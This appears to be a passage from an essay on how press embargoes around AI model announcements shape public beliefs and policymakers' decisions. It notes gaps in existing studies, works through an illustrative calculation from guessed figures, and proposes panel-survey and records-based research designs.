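None of these studies traces an announcement from the terms of access to a person's belief or a legislator's vote. The AP-NORC survey measured opinions without recording which stories people had read. Hoes and Gilardi chose which stories participants read, so they could measure an immediate effect on beliefs, but their experiment involved no embargo or preview. Wei and colleagues asked experts about influence without tracing any decision to a specific claim.

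A calculation from guessed figures shows how small the effect on the public could be. Suppose a close-hold embargo raises the share of readers who see a claim without outside comment from 50% to 70%, and that these readers rate the danger 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale than readers who do see outside comment. The average rating would then rise by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points, which an ordinary opinion survey could not detect. The true effect could be larger if the claim reached people repeatedly, or smaller if they soon forgot it.

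Researchers could measure part of this path at the next big launch by asking a panel of people factual questions beforehand, showing them real launch stories with or without an outside expert's comment, and repeating the questions a month later. This would show whether leaving out the comment gives readers lasting mistaken beliefs. The researchers would still need newsroom records to find out how often an embargo was the reason a story had no outside comment.

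A study of policymakers would need a different design because many of them do not depend on the news. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos directly, so a rule that let reporters consult experts before launch would not have changed what those officials heard first. A researcher could use meeting calendars, briefing papers and public records requests to establish when each official learned of a claim, whether anyone outside the company had tested it by then, and what the official did next. The most informative comparison would be between officials who heard the same warning at about the same time, some with test results and some without.
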